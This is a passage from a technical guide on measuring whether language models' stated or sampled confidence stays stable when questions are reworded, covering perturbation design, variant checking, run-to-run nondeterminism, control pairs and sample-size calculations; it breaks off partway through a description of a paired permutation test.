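The confidence a model states tends to be coarse. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, found that models of the time, including GPT-4, mostly gave figures between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five. This rounding can hide a shift in confidence or exaggerate one. If a model rounds to the nearest 5%, estimates of 92% and 88% both become 90%, while estimates of 92.6% and 92.4% become 95% and 90%.

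For a model that rounds to the nearest multiple of g, each figure can be off by g/2, so the two together can misstate a shift by up to g:

|true shift| ≤ |reported shift| + g

If a service reports confidence in steps of g = 0.05 and the tolerance is 0.10, a pass guarantees only that the underlying estimates differ by no more than 0.15. Tolerances of 0.06 and 0.07 give the same results, because the reported shift is always a multiple of 0.05.

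The confidence figure also depends on how the tester asks for it. "How confident are you?" could draw a remark about the model's general ability, whereas "What is the probability that this answer is correct?" asks about a specific outcome that is either true or false. The tester can request the answer and the number together, or ask for the number in a second message. Since even equivalent rating prompts can shift the figure, a tester measuring the effect of rewording a question should use exactly the same confidence instruction with the original and the variant.

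### Asking the same question repeatedly

In repeated sampling, the tester sends the identical question k times and uses the share of matching replies as the confidence. The model does not have to state its own confidence, but the result depends on the temperature, which the tester cannot set or see on many hosted models.

For a one-token answer the effect is easy to work out. If a model gives one answer a probability of p at a temperature of 1, and its only rival gets 1 − p, then at a temperature of T the first answer's probability is

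p_T = p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

Agreement confidence from a hosted service describes the model together with the company's sampling settings, and it could shift if the company changed those settings. For example, with the same model, an answer's probability of 0.70 at a temperature of 1 rises to about 0.84 at 0.5 and falls to about 0.60 at 2. A comparison between an original and a variant is still fair if both were run with the same settings.

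Small samples are a bigger difficulty. When the true share is p, the standard error of the measured share, its typical distance from p, is

√(p(1 − p)/k)

With p at 0.8 and ten replies, the standard error is about 0.13, which is larger than many tolerances a tester might choose. If a tester asked the same question in two batches of ten, the two scores would differ by more than 0.10 about 39% of the time by chance alone. With a hundred replies per batch, the standard error falls to 0.04.

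The cost of a test grows with the number of replies collected for each input. For 200 questions in two wordings each, with replies averaging 500 output tokens including reasoning, one reply per input costs $8 at Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens. Ten replies per input cost $80, and a hundred cost $800. Some services could once return several replies to a single request, but Gemini 3.8 Flash now returns an error if that option is set, so each reply from it needs a separate request.

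Repeated sampling gives a figure for every answer that came up, so a tester can compare confidence even when the most common answer changes. Suppose ten samples from the original wording give 1869 six times and 1859 four times, and ten from the variant give the reverse. A tester using verbalized confidence would have to leave this pair out of the stability check because the answer has changed. With the full counts, the tester can report that the share for 1869 fell from 0.6 to 0.4.

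Agreement among replies can also predict correctness better than a single confidence figure, as it did in Matta and colleagues' test of the Qwen model. However, that test covered only one model and one set of factual questions, and measuring agreement cost more because it required sixteen replies per question.

### Asking the question in different words

A tester who cannot raise the temperature can still create variety by rewording the question. Salimian, Uddin and colleagues (2025) turned this into a method in *Perceived Confidence Scoring for Data Annotation with Zero-Shot LLMs*. They used it for classification, where the model assigns a text to a category such as positive or negative. The model labels the original text and reworded versions that should have the same label, and each label's score is its weighted share of the votes:

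score(label) = (sum of the weights of the versions that got this label) / (sum of all the weights)

Suppose the model labels a review and three rewordings of it, and calls three of the four versions positive. With equal weights, "positive" scores 0.75. If the version with a different label has a weight of 0.1 and the others have 0.3 each, the score is 0.90. The weights let a tester discount a kind of rewording that often misleads the model. Choosing weights that improve accuracy requires labeled examples, so a tester without them has to use equal weights. With four equally weighted versions, the winning label's score can take only a few values, which makes it even coarser than most confidence figures that models state.

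Choosing the label with the highest score raised accuracy by 4.96% for Llama-3-8B, 9.39% for Gemma-2-9B and 10.52% for Mistral-7B, all small open-weight models. When the researchers combined the three models, the method beat a simple majority vote by 7.75%. These gains show that votes across rewordings help to pick the right label, but a calibration test would be needed to show whether a score of 0.75 means a 75% chance of being right.

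Rewording a question catches only mistakes that depend on its wording. A model that has learned the wrong year for an event may repeat it under every wording and get a perfect consistency score.

### The circularity in testing agreement

A model generates its verbalized confidence anew with each response, so a test can simply reword the input and check whether the stated confidence changes. The same test is circular for a confidence score based on agreement across rewordings, because that score already measures how much rewording changes the answer.

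The problem becomes clearer with some notation. Let p_w be the probability that a model answers 1869 under wording w, and let p̄ be the average over all wordings. If the tester picks a wording at random and asks once, the variance of the result (1 for 1869, 0 for anything else) splits into two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p_w(1 − p_w) + variance of p_w

The first part is randomness across repeated runs of the same wording. The second is the effect of changing the wording, which a stability test is supposed to detect. A single agreement score cannot separate the two, as a comparison of two imaginary models shows.

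| | p_w under four wordings | Average | Variance within wordings | Variance between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Model B | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0 |

Model A always gives the same reply to the same wording, but one wording reverses its answer. Model B is equally uncertain under every wording. If the tester asks once under each wording, both models give 1869 an average score of 0.75, although A violates the stability relation badly and B satisfies it perfectly. Asking several times under each wording and keeping the batches separate would distinguish the two models.

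A careless design can also guarantee a pass. Suppose a tester scores an original using three rewordings, then treats one of those rewordings as the variant and scores it using the original and the other two. Both scores come from the same four texts, so if the tester reuses the replies, the scores are identical whatever the model does. More generally, if each score uses k equally weighted replies and the two scores share m of them, the score for any answer can shift by at most (k − m)/k. For example, if they share three of four replies, the shift is at most 0.25.

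A tester can compute the score from one set of variants and test it on a separate set. For example, the tester could write forty wordings of a question, divide them at random into two sets of twenty, and compare the scores from each set. If the scores differ widely, twenty wordings are too few to give a dependable score for that question.

Large sets of wordings are necessary because a score based on a few votes is noisy. If a model answers 1869 for three-quarters of all possible wordings and never for the rest, the scores of two separate sets of four wordings would typically differ by about 0.31, and those of two sets of twenty by about 0.14. Chance alone can produce differences of that size, so they don't show that a particular edit had an effect.

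Random division checks the score's precision. To measure the effect of a specific edit, such as adding typos, a tester should choose a kind of edit that plays no part in computing the score. The tester can take twenty correctly spelled wordings, make a misspelled copy of each, and compute a score for each set. Matching each wording with its own copy cancels much of the variation between wordings, so the difference between the two scores mostly reflects the typos and the randomness of individual replies.

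### Asking another model

The last method relies on a second model instead of the hosted model's own assessment of its answer. The second model takes the question and the answer and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. Pinocchio, a predictor of this kind, reached an AUROC of 0.862. Training such a predictor requires answers marked right or wrong, but a tester who has none can use a predictor that is already trained.

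A stability test then examines the predictor, whose estimate for answer y to question x is g(x, y). The tester can reword the question as x′, keep the answer y, and compare g(x, y) with g(x′, y). The hosted model is not involved in this comparison, so any change in the estimate comes from the predictor.

In ordinary use, the hosted model would answer the reworded question afresh, perhaps in slightly different words, y′. The total shift then has two parts:

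g(x′, y′) − g(x, y) = [g(x′, y) − g(x, y)] + [g(x′, y′) − g(x′, y)]

Suppose the predictor gives 0.80 for the original pair, 0.74 after the question changes and 0.60 after the new answer replaces the old one. Rewording the question accounts for 0.06 of the 0.20 drop, and the new answer accounts for the other 0.14. If both answers mean 1869, the whole drop violates the stability relation, but it does not show that the hosted model became less confident. The predictor's score may have fallen only because the new sentence is longer or more hesitant.

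## Making small changes that preserve the question

A shift in confidence counts against a model only if the original and the variant contain the same question and the same information. Researchers designed most published changes to test answers or labels, which has a looser requirement. Testers who reuse these changes to test confidence have to check that they meet the stricter one.

### A catalogue of changes

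Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from 44 papers, and the most common requirement was that the output stay equivalent. The table lists the changes most useful for testing confidence. The last row applies to models that accept images.

| Change | Example | What it tests | How it can change the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typo | "canal" → "cnaal" | Tolerance of misspelled text | The slip can produce another word ("tired" → "tried") or hide the word that matters |
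| Synonym | "tallest building" → "highest building" | Dependence on particular words | The tallest mountain from base to peak is Mauna Kea, but the highest above sea level is Everest |
| Paraphrase | "In what year did the canal open?" → "When did the canal open?" | Dependence on the phrasing as a whole | The new version may drop a condition (here, that the answer is a year) or add a hint |
| Active to passive | "Who designed the bridge?" → "By whom was the bridge designed?" | Dependence on grammar | "Everyone here speaks two languages" allows each person a different pair, while "Two languages are spoken by everyone here" suggests one pair |
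| Word order | "I really liked this movie" → "This movie I really liked" | Dependence on the position of words | Moving "only" or "not" changes what it applies to |
| Layout and punctuation | Extra line breaks, no question mark | Dependence on formatting | "The students who passed" are some of the students, but "the students, who passed," are all of them |
| Order of answer options | 1869 moves from B to D | Preference for a letter or position | "Both A and B" and "none of the above" depend on the order |
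| Image brightness or position | A slightly darker photo, or one moved by a few pixels | Dependence on lighting and framing | Darkening can suggest evening, and a shift can push an object out of the picture |

One typo per question is usually enough. Cho and colleagues' software turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?", a change that justifies lower confidence in the answer. A tester can avoid most such cases by swapping two neighbouring letters in one long word, leaving names and numbers alone, and checking a dictionary to make sure the result isn't a real word.

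In *ConfProBench*, Zhou, Chang and Wu (2025) tested models that grade each step of a worked solution to a science problem and state a confidence for each grade. Their synonym swaps had to leave technical terms, numbers and formulas unchanged, which is sensible because "speed" and "velocity" are near-synonyms in conversation but different quantities in physics. They also limited grammatical changes to six kinds and applied only one at a time, so that a shift in confidence would have one likely cause.

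Paraphrasing offers more variety but less control. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* used a model to write the paraphrases, with instructions to preserve the meaning, avoid negations and keep questions in question form. In *Brittlebench*, which measures the effect of small edits on models' test scores, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that paraphrases lowered most models' scores less than typos did. They suggest that a language model may standardize the wording as it paraphrases, which could make a question easier. In that case, higher confidence in the variant would be justified. Models may also favour their own text, so a model other than the one being tested should write the paraphrases. Cho and colleagues used one model as both paraphraser and test subject, and they list this as a possible source of bias.

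When the answer options are reordered, the tester should match them by their text, not their letter, before comparing confidence. A model that chose 1869 as option B and then as option D has not changed its answer.

*TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) grades each kind of image change from 0 to 5 by severity, so three kinds make 6³ = 216 combinations. It also scores the altered images with an automatic measure of realism, but of two images with equal scores, one could be easy to identify and the other impossible. Someone therefore has to look at the images. Zhou and colleagues did so after rotating pictures and inverting their colours, though inverting colours would invalidate a question whose answer depends on colour, such as one about litmus paper.

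### Three places to make the change

A request for an answer with a confidence figure usually has three parts:

- the question, such as "In what year did the Suez Canal open?"
- the instruction on how to answer, such as "Give only the year."
- the instruction on how to state confidence, such as "Then give the probability, from 0 to 1, that your answer is correct."

Rewording the question shows whether confidence depends on how a user phrases it. The task instruction and the request for a confidence figure usually come from a developer. Rewording the task instruction shows whether confidence depends on the developer's template. Rewording the request for a figure tests the method of measuring confidence, since the question and the task stay the same.

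Xia and colleagues varied the answering instruction and the confidence instruction separately. Verbalized confidence had an average standard deviation of 0.014 across answering instructions and 0.087 across confidence instructions. A tester who changed both at once could not tell how much of a shift came from each.

Some of that larger spread may come from the variants themselves. In one version, the model had to choose from thirteen phrases, which the researchers converted to numbers. The top phrase, "Almost Certain", became 0.95, so a model that would otherwise have written 0.99 had to drop by 0.04. "Likely" and "Probably" both became 0.70. Another version replaced "probability" with "certainty", but as printed it also changed the scale from 0–1 to 0–10.

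*Look It Up* (2025) made a cleaner change, comparing an instruction to rate confidence between 0 and 1 with one to accompany the answer with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.88, but the correlation would be the same if one instruction had lowered every score by the same amount.

Small changes to the answering instructions can also change the task. "Think it through, then give the year" prompts more reasoning than "Give only the year", which may make the answer more reliable. Adding "Answer only if you are sure" changes which questions the model answers.

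The tester can separate the three effects by starting from one complete prompt and changing one part at a time. With three alternatives for each part, this takes 10 prompts per question, including the original. Testing every combination takes 4³ = 64 prompts, but it also shows whether a paraphrase causes problems only under a particular instruction. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) similarly paired each of four answering instructions with 30 paraphrases of each question, for a total of 120 prompts per question.

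### Changes that are safe for labels but not for confidence

A label test requires the correct label y to be the same for the original x and the variant x′. A confidence test also requires the evidence for that label to be equally strong:

P(y is correct | x) = P(y is correct | x′)

Karanam and Bhargav changed "The movie was good" to "The movie was great" and treated the meaning as unchanged. But "great" is stronger praise than "good", so the label should stay positive while confidence may properly rise. A classifier whose confidence stays the same may have failed to detect the difference.

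Salimian and colleagues changed "The White House strongly criticized the US Supreme Court" to "The White House didn't weakly criticize the US Supreme Court". The second sentence could mean that the White House criticized the Court strongly or didn't criticize it at all, so a model that labels it as critical should be less sure of the label. Their synonym example replaces "criticized" with "condemned", which is harsher. Their passive-voice example is sound, because a sentence that begins "Amazon has been sued by" and names the same parties describes the same event.

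In *Test It Before You Trust It*, Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025) changed the question "Would it be common to find a penguin in Miami?" in one variant to ask about a female penguin, and expected the same answer. The answer should still be no, but confidence in it could reasonably rise, because finding a female penguin cannot be more common than finding a penguin of either sex.

Cho and colleagues' catalogue contains two relations for sentiment that conflict. Under one, reversing the case of every letter leaves the sentiment unchanged, while under the other, putting nouns and adjectives in capitals strengthens it. Both changes turn "great film" into "GREAT FILM".

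Romanou and colleagues count an edit as preserving meaning if the expected answer stays the same and no necessary information is lost. By this standard, 99.8% of the cases they judged preserved all crucial information. The standard suits a study of accuracy, but it would also accept a variant that adds a helpful hint. One of their four groups of edits does add material, such as personas and explanations.

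*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) treats whether a changed text keeps its label and whether it keeps its meaning as separate questions for human readers. Keeping the meaning is harder. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) asked crowd workers whether automatic word swaps preserved the meaning. TextFooler did best of the programs compared, yet at most 24% of its swaps scored above "Somewhat Agree". These programs look for swaps that fool a classifier, so ordinary synonym replacement may preserve meaning better.

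### Checking the variants

The tester should write the rejection rules before generating any variants and apply them before seeing any confidence figures. Otherwise it is tempting to find fault with the variants that produced awkward results. For a confidence test, the tester should reject a variant if:

- it has a different set of correct answers from the original
- it adds or removes a fact, hint or condition
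- it alters a name, number, unit or technical term
- it makes a statement stronger, weaker or more doubtful
- a typo has produced another word or hidden an important one
- it contains a change that the tester did not intend.

An automatic check can remove the worst variants with little effort. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026), a study of stereotypes in four languages, kept paraphrases that scored at least 0.7 for similarity and less than 0.8 for contradiction, measured in both directions. This filter could still accept "good" and "great", which are similar and do not contradict each other. A stricter check requires each text to imply the other. "The movie was great" implies that it was good, but the reverse does not hold, so the pair should fail. Questions do not imply anything by themselves, so the tester first has to turn both questions into statements by filling in the same answer.

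People should then read a random sample of the remaining variants. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) recommends asking them whether the change preserves the meaning. Readers who are asked about similarity may approve two sentences just because they differ by a few words. Tests of confidence need a second question, such as "Does either version make the answer easier to work out?" *The Missing Minimal Pair* planted mismatched pairs among the real ones to check that its readers were paying attention.

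Testers often use a language model to judge whether two questions are equivalent, and its mistakes become mistakes in the test. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compared an automatic check with human judgments on 1,072 pairs and found agreement of 96.9% to 98.0%, depending on the dataset. A judge can reach a similarly high figure and still be poor at spotting bad variants, meaning those that change the question's meaning. Suppose 100 of 1,000 variants are bad, and the judge accepts 882 of the 900 good ones and 20 of the 100 bad ones. It is right 96.2% of the time but misses a fifth of the bad variants. A judge that accepted everything would be right 90% of the time. Testers should therefore report the share of good variants accepted and the share of bad variants rejected separately.

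Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tried keeping only the paraphrases that every judge accepted, with models such as GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 as judges, and its main findings held. Two judges that each miss 20% of bad variants would together miss 4% if their errors were independent. Language models probably make some of the same mistakes, so the real figure would lie between 4% and 20%.

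A judge can also be sensitive to how its instructions are worded. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that models gave inconsistent verdicts when those instructions were rephrased. A tester can run the judge with two or three wordings of the instructions and send any pair that gets mixed verdicts to a human reader.

The stability relation also requires judging whether the two answers mean the same thing. Terragni (2026) points out in *From Untestable to Testable* that a similarity score used for this purpose becomes part of the oracle. Xia and colleagues asked two people to check how GPT-4o had grouped answers by meaning. One approved 97.5% of the groupings and the other 96.5%.

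The tester should keep every discarded variant and record its original, the kind of change, the rule it broke, and who or what rejected it. Zhou and colleagues replaced each failed variant with a new attempt until one passed, which leaves no gaps in the dataset. Keeping a record of the failed attempts would also show which changes most often go wrong. Discards can also bias the test. If ambiguous questions lose the most variants, the questions that remain will be unusually clear, and the model may look more stable than it is in ordinary use.

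### Auditing the failures

Even careful checking lets some bad variants through, so the tester should also audit the results. In an invented example, a tester runs 1,000 pairs, and confidence shifts by more than the tolerance in 120 of them. The tester reads 40 of these failures, chosen at random, and finds that the variant changed the meaning in 10. If that rate holds for all 120, about 30 failures are invalid and about 90 are valid. Because the sample is small, the number of valid failures could plausibly be anywhere from 77 to 103.

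A few bad variants are enough to cause this problem. Thirty pairs are 3% of the 1,000, about the rate at which people disagreed with the automatic check in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*. When a change in meaning moves the model's confidence, the bad pairs are concentrated among the failures.

Rerunning failed tests does not remove the false alarms caused by faulty edits. When Cho and colleagues ran their failed tests nine more times, 46% of these false alarms failed in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the genuine failures. A failure caused by a faulty edit can therefore look especially reliable.

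Auditing only the failures leaves the other 880 pairs unread. Some of those variants may also have changed the meaning, in which case the model passed an invalid test. The tester cannot get a failure rate by dividing 90 by 1,000, because the 1,000 include an unknown number of invalid pairs.

Suppose the tester also reads 100 of the passing pairs and finds five invalid, which suggests about 44 among the 880. That leaves 1,000 − 30 − 44 = 926 valid pairs and a failure rate of 90/926, or 9.7%. The 44 are worth examining, because confidence may have stayed the same when it should have changed. The people checking the pairs should see passing and failing ones mixed together, without the confidence figures, so that the result cannot influence their judgment of the text.

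### Companion tests that demand a change

Because a constant confidence figure passes every invariance test, the tester also needs directional companions, which are edits after which confidence should move.

Negation is the simplest, but the tester has to fix what the confidence refers to. If a model answers "Yes, 0.95" to "Did the Suez Canal open in 1869?", it can properly answer "No, 0.95" to "Is it false that the Suez Canal opened in 1869?" The answer has reversed, and the confidence in it should stay the same. The tester should instead ask for the probability of a statement and then of its negation, which should add up to 1:

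|c(statement) + c(negation) − 1| ≤ ε

A constant 0.95 gives a total of 1.90 and fails. A constant 0.50 passes, so negation is not enough on its own.

A second companion test changes a fact. The tester supplies a short passage that gives the opening year as 1869 and asks how likely it is that 1869 is the year stated in the passage. The variant changes the year in the passage to 1871 and asks the same question, and confidence should fall sharply. The question has to refer to the passage, because otherwise high confidence in 1869 could still be correct, based on the model's training data.

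The third puts forward a wrong answer for rating. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took plausible wrong answers from another model's mistakes on the same question. Where no other model had made a mistake, they supplied the correct answer to a different question, to check that confidence could drop at all. Such an answer can be absurd, like "Oslo" for the year a canal opened, so a tester can use it without knowing the right year. If y is the model's own answer and w is the absurd one, the relation is

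c(y) − c(w) > ε

No constant figure can satisfy this. The test is still easy to pass, though, and a plausible wrong answer such as 1859 makes it harder. Kim and Kang found that stated confidence barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones. Without an answer key, the tester can still use a plausible alternative by checking that confidences in two conflicting answers total no more than 1, as they should.

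Both answers should be written in the same form and attributed to the same source. Kim and Kang found that stated confidence depends on how a correct answer is written. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares ratings of the same answer when it is presented as the model's own and when it is presented as the user's. If the tester presents 1869 as the model's answer and 1859 as the user's, a drop in confidence may partly reflect who proposed the year.

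Companions need the same checking as other variants. Racharak and colleagues changed "common" to "not uncommon" in their penguin question and expected the answer to reverse. The two phrases mean nearly the same thing, so a model that read the question correctly and kept its answer would have failed the test.

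## Separating the effect of a change from run-to-run variation

A model can give different confidence figures for the same question. If it answers "1869" at 0.95 on one run and at 0.85 on the next, a shift of 0.10 after a rewording may have nothing to do with the rewording. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent prompts repeatedly to GPT-4o mini at a temperature of 0, where the software should always pick the most probable token. Distinct replies numbered 24% of the runs when the prompt stayed identical and 57% when Nicholson reworded it. These figures count any difference in wording, so they overstate differences in meaning. Without the identical runs, a reader would have attributed all of the variety to the rewording.

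### Why identical requests get different replies

The most obvious cause of run-to-run variation is sampling, the random choice of tokens at temperatures above 0. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked models the same multiple-choice questions ten times. Llama 3 8B Instruct chose the same option at least nine times on 79% of questions at a temperature of 0.3, but on only 50% at 1.0. The much larger Llama 3.3 70B did so on 98% at 0.3 and 94% at 1.0.

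Some services accept a seed, a number that makes the random draws repeatable. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) points out that neither a seed nor a temperature of 0 controls the rest of the service. The remaining variation starts with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of addition. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

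Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces how this reaches the user:

1. A service groups requests from different users into a batch and processes them together. The size of the batch depends on traffic.
2. The software splits up its long sums in a way that depends on the batch size, so the same request can have its numbers added in a different order at busy and quiet times.
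3. Rounding then produces slightly different scores for the candidate tokens.
4. Where two candidates nearly tie, the difference can put the other one first.
5. Each later token depends on the earlier ones, so the rest of the reply can change too.

Repeating the same batch would give an identical result. The variation looks random to a user only because other people's traffic is unpredictable.

Thinking Machines Lab sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen model 1,000 times at a temperature of 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical, although such software took 1.6 to 2.1 times as long in a speed test on a smaller model. Testers who run open-weight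 models can use it themselves, but users of a hosted service depend on the company to adopt it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version for SGLang, a program that serves models.

A few changed tokens can affect many replies. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) had a small Qwen model solve 256 mathematics problems, first one at a time and then in batches of 32. Fewer than 1% of tokens changed, but 53.8% of the solutions differed somewhere. Those solutions averaged only 119 tokens. A model that reasons at length before answering has many more chances to diverge before it states its confidence.

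Hardware and number formats can also cause run-to-run variation, because a service may send two requests to machines that are set up differently. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that rounding differences were eight times as large in bfloat16, a format commonly used to run models, as in the more precise float16. In 32-bit arithmetic, they saw no changed tokens in 32,640 steps.

### Where token probabilities vary most

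Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how batching affects the probabilities themselves. They ran four open-weight models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on four kinds of processor, three from NVIDIA and one from Huawei. They placed each of ten test questions in batches of 2 to 16 with randomly chosen others, and repeated each setup 50 times. They compared probabilities only until the replies diverged, so the preceding text was identical in every comparison.

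The analysis covered the ten most probable tokens at each position. For about 90% of these, the highest and lowest probabilities across the 50 runs differed by less than 0.0001, and for roughly 1% the gap reached 0.05. These figures understate the noise at intermediate probabilities, because most of the candidates had probabilities close to 0. Variation was tiny near 0 and 1 but substantial between about 0.2 and 0.8 (the paper's abstract gives the range as 0.1 to 0.9). The pattern was similar for every model and processor, and in a further comparison of Gemma models with 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Larger batches increased the variation.

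The explanation lies in how a model turns scores into probabilities. With two candidate tokens whose scores differ by z, the first has the probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

A small change δ in z moves p by about p(1 − p)δ. If rounding changes z by 0.1, a probability of 0.50 moves by 0.025, but a probability of 0.99 moves by only 0.001. Fu and colleagues confirmed that the scores varied by similar amounts at every probability.

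A single tolerance for token probabilities is therefore too strict in the middle of the scale and too loose at the ends. Moving from 0.50 to 0.52 takes a change in z of just 0.08, which could come from rounding, while the same-sized move from 0.99 to 0.97 takes a change of 1.12. The experiments used one processor at a time, and a large hosted model spread over several may vary more between runs.

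### When the model changes during a test

A company can also change the model behind a name, as Google did with Gemini 3.7 Flash. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for such changes by sending the single letter "x" to 189 hosted endpoints every hour and requesting one token with its logprobs. An endpoint is one model as served by one company. Individual logprobs fluctuate, so the researchers compared averages from two adjacent windows of 24 replies:

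S = average over tokens of |mean logprob in window 1 − mean logprob in window 2|

They reported a change only when S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Thirty-four of the suspected changes involved open-weight models, where a user might expect the published weights to guarantee stability. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

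The total is 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, a week-long test would have about a 1.6% chance of spanning a change, and a month-long test about 7%. The strict threshold probably missed smaller changes. The method also cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, though either could disturb a confidence test.

If a service returns no logprobs, a tester can watch for changes in the output text. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) searched for "border inputs", prompts for which the two most likely next tokens have equal or nearly equal probabilities. At a temperature of 0, repeated requests return a mix of the two tokens. A slight change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing. The researchers sent up to five such prompts to each of 53 endpoints, repeating each prompt three times a day, and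 detected lasting changes on eight endpoints within 23 days. The hosting company Together AI's public log confirmed one case, in which requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters had started going to a different model with 14 billion.

Some faults affect only some requests. Anthropic had infrastructure bugs in 2025 that went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Repeating a test the next day might not reveal such a fault, because both days' results could contain the same mix of good and bad replies.

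### Control pairs and interleaving

A control pair, which is two runs of the identical input, measures the combined variation from all of these sources, so the tester does not have to identify them. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty treat such a control as essential in their experiments because without it they could not have attributed a difference to batching.

Confidence can also shift because traffic or the model itself changes between the originals and the variants. *Belief-State Engine*, a 2026 paper on planning with language models, reduced this risk by running the methods it compared on the same day. A tester can also send each question in a block of four, in the order original, variant, variant, original. The two originals and the two variants have the same average position in the block, so a steady drift in confidence cancels out. The tester should reverse the order in half of the blocks,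 chosen at random.

Suppose all four replies give the answer 1869, with confidences of 0.90, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.95. The originals average 0.925 and the variants 0.825, a fall of 0.10. The same block contains two control pairs, each with a gap of 0.05.

The original and changed wordings each need a control because their run-to-run variation can differ. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching disturbed more than half of a model's steps at some input lengths and none at others. At 384 tokens the disturbance disappeared only in batches of 32, while at 512 tokens it disappeared at every batch size they tried. A variant a few words longer than the original could therefore vary more or less between runs for reasons unrelated to its meaning.

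Pinhanez and colleagues avoided commercial services partly because a service might cache replies and return them when the same request is repeated. The control pairs would then match perfectly, and the tester would attribute all the ordinary run-to-run variation to the rewording. Identical long replies are a warning sign of caching, particularly at a temperature above 0.

The tester should count only the shift beyond the control. If 15% of original–variant pairs move by more than the tolerance, but so do 9% of control pairs, the rewording accounts for a difference of 6 percentage points. To measure the size of the shifts, the tester can compare squared gaps, where o₁ and o₂ are the two original figures and v₁ and v₂ the two variant figures:

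excess = mean of (v − o)² − ½[mean of (o₁ − o₂)² + mean of (v₁ − v₂)²]

Here v and o stand for one figure from each wording. Independent noise adds the same amount on average to both parts, so it cancels and leaves the mean squared shift caused by the rewording. In a small test the result can be negative, in which case the tester cannot distinguish the shift from noise.

### How many replies one question needs

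Agreement confidence is especially noisy, as the earlier comparison of two batches of ten replies showed. At a true share of 0.8, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of

√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2/10) ≈ 0.18

The average absolute gap between the two scores is about 0.14, even though nothing has changed. Testing more questions of this kind would not shrink that average, only estimate it more precisely.

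| Replies per wording | Standard error of the difference | Average absolute gap when nothing has changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 40 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 290 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The last row comes from asking how many replies would reveal a real fall from 0.8 to 0.7. Suppose the tester accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The number of replies needed for each wording is

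n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3)/0.1² ≈ 290

The first two numbers are the normal-distribution values for the 5% risk and the 80% chance. The two wordings together take 580 requests. At two cents a reply, as in the earlier Fable 5.2 example, they cost $11.60 for one question and $2,320 for 200. Larger shifts take far fewer replies to detect, and a fall from 0.8 to 0.5 needs only about 36 per wording.

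Choosing which answer to track can also create a false drop in confidence. Suppose a model is evenly split between 1869 and 1859. The leading answer in a batch of ten has an average share of 0.62, but that same answer's share in a new batch averages 0.50. A tester who picks the leading answer from the original batch and measures its share in the variant batch will therefore see an average fall of 0.12 from the selection alone. The tester can avoid this by choosing the answer in advance from a separate batch.

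### What pooling can and cannot detect

A tester who only wants to know whether a kind of edit lowers confidence on average can spread the 290 replies per wording across many questions. If confidence fell from 0.8 to 0.7 on every question, 29 questions with ten replies per wording would be enough. With 100 questions and ten replies per wording, the average shift has a standard error of about 0.02, so a fall of 0.10 would be easy to detect. That takes 2,000 requests, compared with 58,000 to test each of the 100 questions separately.

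Real questions will not all shift by the same amount. If the true shifts have a standard deviation of s across Q questions, and each wording gets k replies, the standard error of the average shift becomes

√((0.37/k + s²)/Q)

where 0.37 is the sum 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3 from before. More replies reduce only the first term, while more questions reduce both. For a fixed budget, a tester interested in the average should therefore prefer many questions with few replies each.

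The average shift doesn't show which questions are unstable. An average fall of 0.03 could mean that confidence fell by 0.03 on every question, or by 0.30 on one in ten and not at all on the rest. Rises and falls can also cancel. If confidence rises from 0.8 to 0.9 on half the questions and falls from 0.8 to 0.7 on the other half, the average shift is zero, but the excess formula gives 0.01, the square of 0.10. This shows that confidence changed on some questions. To find out which ones, the tester needs more replies to each question.

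### A paired permutation test

A permutation test shows how often chance alone would produce a shift as large as the one observed. It doesn't assume that confidence follows a bell curve, which suits figures that take only a few values. For an average shift, the procedure is:

1. Collect the replies in interleaved blocks, and subtract each question's average original confidence from its average variant confidence.
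2. Average these differences over all questions to get the observed shift, T.
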